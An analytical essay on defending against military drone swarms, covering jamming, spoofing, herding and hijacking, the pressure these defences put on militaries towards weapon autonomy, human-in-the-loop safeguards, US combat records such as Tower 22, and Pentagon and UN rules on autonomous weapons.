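Jamming has long been used against drones, but mostly to cut the link between a drone and its human pilot. Most drones today have a pilot, and a jammer that drowns out the pilot's signal makes the drone fly home or fall out of the sky. Pettyjohn and Campbell rate this among the most effective defences against commercial models. Scharre wanted to cut the links between the robots in a swarm, and success against piloted drones doesn't prove that this would work. Pettyjohn and Campbell wrote in 2025 that truly autonomous swarms would "soon be a reality", so the jamming they had studied involved few, if any, swarms.

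The war in Ukraine has produced several ways to resist jamming. Both sides fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's commands without a radio signal. The cable limits the drone's range and can catch on trees. Other drones steer themselves over the last part of the flight, when jamming is likely to be strongest, or use radios that hop between frequencies. A Shahed on a programmed route needs no signal from a pilot. None of these methods requires drones to coordinate, so a massed attack by uncoordinated drones can use them as easily as a swarm can.

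If the defender collapses a swarm, each robot may still know where it was going. In Scharre's picture of fifty drones attacking a ship, if the ten heading for the radar went down, the others would not learn of it and could not take over that task, but they would still fly at their own assigned targets. Collapsing the swarm helps much more when the targets can move. In the Taiwan exercise, the Marines on Yonaguni could keep repositioning their vehicles, and a drone that relied on an old report might find nothing there. Programmed coordinates are enough to hit a fixed target such as a fuel depot.

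Scharre's account of D-Day gives a reason for caution. The airdrop over Normandy scattered Allied paratroopers and wrecked their detailed plans, but the Germans found the resulting small groups very hard to counter. The paratroopers could fight on without orders because they knew the general aim. A robot with a clear enough task and good enough sensors might also be able to fight on without orders.

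Scharre proposed using smoke or other obscurants to counter co-observation by stopping the drones from seeing one another. This might help more than he claimed, since the smoke could also hide the drones' targets. Pettyjohn and Campbell list the smoke grenade among cheap ways to blind sensors briefly. But smoke can also blind the defender's cameras, including those that help aim guns or lasers.

### Herding

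Scharre only sketched the idea of trapping a swarm, but engineers have since worked out parts of it mathematically. In *Aerial Swarm Defense Using Interception and Herding Strategies*, Vishnu Chipade and Dimitra Panagou (2023) studied a team of drones defending a circular area. Some of the drones form a closed barrier, called a "StringNet", around the attacking swarm. They then move the barrier towards a safe area, and the attackers move with it because they avoid touching it.

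Herding works only on attackers that steer away from defenders, which Chipade and Panagou call "risk-averse". Against "risk-taking" attackers, which press on towards the target regardless, the defenders go back to interception and try to hit each one individually. An algorithm divides the defenders between the two jobs and reassigns them if the swarm splits or some of its members dash for the target. Chipade and Panagou demonstrated the combined method in simulations, where they could set how the attackers behaved.

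A real enemy has little reason to build risk-averse attackers. The buffalo jump worked because the animals were afraid of the hunters. A one-way attack drone destroys itself when it succeeds, and Scharre's case for swarms depends on robots that their owners are willing to lose. Such a drone has to avoid colliding with its neighbours, but its programmers can make it ignore everything else, or stop avoiding anything once it is near the target. Herding seems more promising against surveillance drones, which their owners want back.

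Even with cautious attackers, the defenders have to detect the swarm early, reach it and close the ring before it arrives. They also need enough drones to surround it, and with that many they could often ram the attackers instead. Ramming destroys a defending drone each time, so herding would make sense where those drones are expensive. It would also make sense where debris would fall on a crowd. Squeezing a swarm into a smaller space could also make it a better target for a microwave pulse, although engineers have so far tested herding and microwave pulses only separately.

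### Hijacking

Russia reported something close to a hijacking in January 2018, when drones attacked its Khmeimim airbase and its naval base at Tartus in Syria. The defence ministry said that air defences shot down seven of the 13 drones and electronic warfare troops took control of the other six. Three of those six landed intact, and three exploded when they hit the ground.

The ministry also said that the drones used satellite navigation to fly to programmed coordinates. That makes them a massed attack, with no sign that they adapted to one another. There was no pilot's signal to imitate, so "control" may have meant only disrupting or faking the navigation signals so that the drones came down early. The ministry did not explain its method, and it had an interest in making its defences look sophisticated. Even by its account, Russia brought the drones down and did not send them against anyone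 else.

Ukraine has used spoofing on a much larger scale. It broadcasts false satellite navigation signals, which cause any Shahed that uses them to miscalculate its position and fly off course. On one night in November 2024, Russia launched 188 drones, a record at the time. Ukraine's air force said it shot down 76 and lost track of about half, and that five flew towards Belarus. It generally attributes such disappearances to electronic warfare, but it is unclear how many of the missing drones were diverted by spoofing. Some may have crashed because of jamming. Russia was also mixing in cheap decoys by then, which carried no warhead and would have come down harmlessly anyway.

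These Shaheds were not a swarm either, since each followed its own programmed route. Ukraine could mislead them without understanding any group behaviour. By hijacking, Scharre meant using the enemy's swarm for one's own purposes, and sending a drone the wrong way falls well short of that. Russia has since fitted antennas that help its drones reject false signals. Drones can also check their position by measuring their own movement or comparing the ground below with a map, although Pettyjohn and Campbell note that backup navigation raises the price.

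Spoofing exposes a gap in Scharre's claim that an enemy can't hijack a decentralised swarm as a whole. Even without a central controller, the robots may still depend on other things in common. If they all rely on the same satellite signals, false signals could mislead them all, however they coordinate. If they all run the same software, they all share its flaws. Scharre also suggested that commanders might steer a swarm with simulated "pheromones" that make targets attractive and threats repellent. An enemy who learned to imitate those signals could steer the swarm too, without capturing any robots.

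## Does defending against swarms push militaries towards more autonomy?

Jamming, spoofing and hijacking all exploit something the robots depend on, such as a radio link or a satellite signal. Reducing that dependence makes a drone harder to stop, and one obvious way to do so is to remove the need for a human operator. These defences therefore give attackers a reason to automate. Automation also lets attackers send more drones at once, which leaves human defenders less time to make decisions.

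### Where the pressure comes from

An attack by 200 piloted drones would take 200 pilots, so software has to do most of the flying. With this much automation, a person still chooses the targets.

Relying mainly on jamming pushes a military's enemies further towards building weapons that choose their own targets. When jamming cuts a drone's link to its operator, the drone can still reach a building using programmed coordinates. But to hit a vehicle that has moved, it has to recognise the vehicle by itself, and nobody can confirm its choice. Guns and microwave weapons don't create this incentive, because they work as well against an autonomous drone as against a piloted one.

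Defenders have little time to react. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that the commander of a US destroyer in the Red Sea said many engagements lasted 9 to 20 seconds. In *Fighting Autonomy with Autonomy*, James Casey (2025), a US Army major, argues that even highly skilled crews on the ground would struggle to find, identify and shoot dozens of fast drones by hand. He wants the remote-controlled machine guns already on Army vehicles to do all this automatically while a soldier supervises. The machine would act unless a person stopped it, which soldiers call having a human "on the loop" rather than "in the loop".

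Casey begins with an imagined battle. A sergeant can press a button to take control of the gun, but he "wasn't sure what to do yet". The gun's computer classifies the approaching drones as hostile and opens fire a moment later. Casey uses the scene to argue for automation, and in his story the classification is correct. But the sergeant's ability to stop the gun is of little use if he has no time to act.

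A defender can also gain time without automating the decision to fire. A radar that detects the same drone three times as far away gives the crew three times as much warning. A microwave weapon can hit a whole cluster at once, so one person could approve a single pulse that disables 49 drones, but could hardly approve 49 separate shots in the same few seconds. The equipment a military buys therefore partly determines how strongly the shortage of time pushes it towards automatic fire.

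### Testing the human firewall

Scharre also proposed "human firewalls", which would instead limit autonomy. Because a hijacked swarm could do so much harm, he wanted swarms to need a person's approval before using force. But an enemy can jam the approval signal, so designers must decide in advance what the robots do without it. If the robots hold their fire, an enemy can stop them from attacking just by jamming the signal, but letting them attack anyway would remove the firewall whenever the signal is jammed.

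The Pentagon's first directive on autonomous weapons, which Scharre helped draft in 2012, barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets if they lost contact with their operators. They could still attack targets that an operator had already selected, so jamming can't block approval given before launch. Such approval suits a fixed target such as a bridge better than a moving column of vehicles, and the operator can't withdraw it if the situation changes during the flight.

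Scharre does not discuss an intruder who removes the human approval step. If that step exists only in the swarm's software, an intruder who can rewrite the software can delete it. Requiring a human in the loop therefore works as a firewall only if the approval depends on something the intruder can't reach, such as a separate circuit that keeps the warhead unarmed until it receives a coded signal.

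The person also needs information that the machine lacks. An operator looking at the same false radar track that the computer is using has no better reason to doubt it. Fifty requests in 40 seconds leave less than a second for each, so a hurried operator may approve whatever the screen shows. Scharre's firewall should work best when the person has few decisions to make and another source of information, such as a camera or a list of friendly flights.

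### Ninety-three drones out of 115

One US Army brigade has left a detailed record of how people make such decisions under attack. Between 18 October 2023 and 7 February 2024, the 2nd Brigade Combat Team of the 10th Mountain Division defended eight bases in the Middle East against Iran-backed militias. According to Pettyjohn and Campbell, it shot down 93 of about 115 drones, or 81%. The brigade's commander gave Task & Purpose a similar total from memory, although his soldiers painted a mural crediting themselves with 110.

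The soldiers did everything by hand, from detecting a drone to deciding it was hostile and firing. They had 30 seconds to two minutes of warning, and most were not air defence specialists. In the Modern War Institute's *Understanding the Counterdrone Fight*, two of the brigade's battalion commanders describe command posts where nine or more people watched the radars, kept friendly aircraft clear and warned the base. Early versions of the radar software required up to 14 mouse clicks to check a suspicious object and fire at it. At one second per click, that would take nearly half of a 30-second warning.

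At first, the crews had to identify each drone by its appearance or its electronic signals before they could fire. One soldier joked that if you waited to see a drone on camera, you would "see it all the way to the crash". On the first day of the attacks at al-Tanf in Syria, identification took so long that a drone hit the base.

The brigade switched to a rule based on location, direction, height, range and speed. The crew could treat an object as hostile if it was somewhere US aircraft were not supposed to be and was flying towards the base at the height and speed of a known enemy drone.

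The rule gave the crews more time, but a computer could apply it just as well. A soldier who approves a shot by following a checklist adds little of the common sense that Scharre hoped people would bring. People matter more where the rule fails, as it did when the militias worked out which corridors US aircraft used for landing and programmed their drones to fly along them. US aircraft were expected in those corridors, so the rule didn't catch the drones, and someone had to notice that they weren't US aircraft.

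The brigade's record is good evidence that people can make these decisions when drones arrive slowly and in small numbers. Most came alone or in pairs, and the largest attack was five Shahed-136s arriving 15 minutes apart. If those five had arrived together and a crew had needed 30 seconds for each, it would have needed two and a half minutes for all of them, which is longer than the brigade ever had. Pettyjohn and Campbell conclude that this one-at-a-time process will fail against larger attacks. The battalion commanders agree that so many clicks would be "a deadly flaw" against a swarm.

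Automation also caused problems. For several months, some of the brigade's interceptors destroyed themselves before reaching their targets or failed to launch, because engineers had programmed them not to engage drones too close to the base. The engineers had not explained this clearly to the commanders. Once the commanders understood the settings, they could adjust them case by case, and the interceptors hit far more of their targets. The safety setting was reasonable, but the commanders had in effect delegated a decision about the use of force without knowing it.

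The deadliest failure of the period was due to human error. On 28 January 2024, a Shahed-101 drone hit the living quarters at Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan near the Syrian border, killing three soldiers and injuring 40. Early assessments suggested that the crew might have mistaken it for a US drone landing. The final investigation found that the radar had detected the Shahed, but the crew, without checking, had dismissed it as "too far away", "moving too slowly" or "possibly birds or trash".

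A human firewall is meant to stop a machine from acting wrongly, but the problem at Tower 22 was that the soldiers didn't act when they should have. Letting the defenses fire automatically would not have been an obvious fix, because a US drone was flying nearby and the older radars in the region showed dozens of false tracks. An alarm that made the crew check every unidentified object might have prevented the deaths while leaving the decision to fire to them.

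### Shooting at drones and shooting at people

When Scharre wrote that humans should stay in the loop for the use of force, US policy already made an exception for defence. The 2012 directive allowed autonomous weapons under human supervision to select and engage targets other than people when protecting crewed bases and vehicles from "time-critical or saturation attacks". Scharre knew this exception well, and the automated defences he described to the Senate in 2015 were of this kind. His rule makes most sense if it applies to attack and allows automatic fire when a defence would otherwise be overwhelmed.

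Automatically firing on drones is morally very different from automatically firing on people, because wrongly shooting down a drone usually destroys only a machine, while wrongly identifying a person as an enemy may kill a civilian. But automatic defence against drones still puts people at risk, since an aircraft that looks like a drone on radar may have a crew. The Patriot air-defence system was involved in friendly-fire incidents in 2003.

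The distinction between targeting equipment and targeting people is harder to draw in attack than in defence. A drone that recognises tanks is selecting equipment, but there are people inside. A rule against selecting humans as targets could permit or forbid such a weapon, depending on the wording. Jamming also encourages attackers to build weapons of this kind.

### Who adopted swarms first?

Scharre expected rivals and armed groups to adopt swarms more readily than the US military, and thought the military might not deal with swarms until enemy ones forced it to. He was right about cheap drones. Pettyjohn and Campbell trace the first surge in US spending on counter-drone weapons to Islamic State's use of drones in the mid-2010s, and a second to the war in Ukraine. The Houthis, who have no modern air force, then drew the US Navy into an expensive defence of Red Sea shipping.

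These groups mostly used drones singly or in massed attacks. The militias in Iraq and Syria programmed theirs to follow fixed routes. By early 2024, according to a US admiral, Houthi attacks included drones that roamed assigned areas in search of targets. That takes a little more autonomy than following a fixed route, but does not by itself make a swarm. Russia's Shahed attacks on Ukraine are also massed attacks, though far larger.

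China may be the strongest case for Scharre's forecast, but the evidence so far concerns purchases and research and doesn't show how well a Chinese swarm would work in a war. China's armed forces ordered a million one-way attack drones in 2024 for delivery by 2026 and are developing autonomous swarms. One Chinese soldier can already control several small grenade-carrying drones at once.

Ukraine has come closer to using a swarm in combat. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times. People chose the target, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes. A typical mission used three drones, and the largest used eight. Casey also cites evidence from recent wars that some drones can identify valuable targets and send their locations to nearby drones, which then attack. That fits an important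 part of Scharre's definition, since what one robot detects changes what another does. Casey does not say how often this happens.

Sceptics can reply that three drones coordinating when to strike are far fewer than the hundreds Scharre imagined, and could not saturate a serious defence. In the same month as the Wall Street Journal's report, Pettyjohn and Campbell still described truly autonomous swarms as a near-future development. Drones that can strike without a person's approval also seem rare. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said they had appeared in some conflicts by November 2026, but not widely. It seems that small coordinated groups have reached the battlefield, while massed attacks have strained defences most.

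This may be because massed attacks are easier than coordinated ones. Coordination requires extra radios or sensors and better software, and it gives the enemy something new to attack. Jamming therefore gives militaries a reason to make drones more autonomous, but not to have them coordinate by radio. Scharre expected growing autonomy to make swarming possible, and it probably will, but attackers have found many uses for autonomous drones that don't coordinate with one another.

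We also need to adjust Scharre's explanation that others would move first because they were less attached to expensive ships and aircraft. It fits the Houthis, but Russia turned to cheap drones despite having a large conventional air force. Ukraine, which has moved faster than most, is an American partner fighting for survival. Urgency seems to matter at least as much as military culture.

On 30 September 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for work on the command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

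### The Pentagon's rules

No US rule requires a human in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, although officials and analysts often refer to one. Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, reissued January 2023), calls for human judgement over the use of force. But it also provides for weapons that, once someone has activated them, select and engage targets without further human involvement.

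The Pentagon allows such weapons but requires senior officials to review many of them. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before the military fields it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". Congress now requires the Pentagon to report and explain any waiver within 30 days, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

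Supervised defence against saturation attacks does not need the senior review if the targets are equipment. The 2023 version extended this exemption to defending uncrewed vehicles, as Breaking Defense reported. A supervised swarm could therefore use automatic fire to protect other robots without the review.

The directive also covers the danger that led Scharre to propose human firewalls. Its list of possible causes of failure includes jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber attacks (Human Rights Watch, 2023). The list dates from the 2012 version, so Scharre was developing a concern that was already part of US policy.

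On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update the 2023 directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could endanger US troops and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgement. Much as Scharre did, he treats human control as a protection for one's own side.

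Scharre developed the argument further after 2015. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), he asked how much damage a malfunctioning or hacked weapon could do before people regained control, and favoured combining human and machine decisions. In his book *Army of None* (2018), he warned of a "flash war", in which opposing autonomous systems react to one another and escalate a conflict before anyone can intervene, much as trading algorithms can crash a stock market. He also suggested that a ban on autonomous weapons that target people might be more practical than a ban on all autonomous weapons. The narrower ban would still allow automatic defence against drones.

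### The case for a ban

Campaigners for a treaty object to machines that kill without human control, because nobody may be accountable for the deaths. They want rules before the weapons become too common to regulate. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations.

States will probably miss that deadline. On 21 November 2026, after a week of talks in Geneva, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed only to "elaborate" a possible agreement by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker overnight. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an agreement with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they were gone. Løvold, who supports a treaty, also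 blames the United States for weakening earlier drafts.

The conference president said the next two years should clarify which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Such an agreement could ban weapons that select people as targets but permit guns that automatically shoot down drones. Supporters of a ban can therefore accept that defenders may need to react faster than people can.

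The harder problem with rules on autonomous weapons is enforcement. A drone that attacks only targets a person has approved may look identical to one that chooses its own, and an army whose radio links keep failing would be tempted to change the software to let its drones choose. Scharre argues that a military's options depend partly on what its enemies do. This makes it difficult for one country to hold back alone, but it is also a reason to want rules that bind its rivals. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works by consensus, so any one of those rivals can block such rules there.
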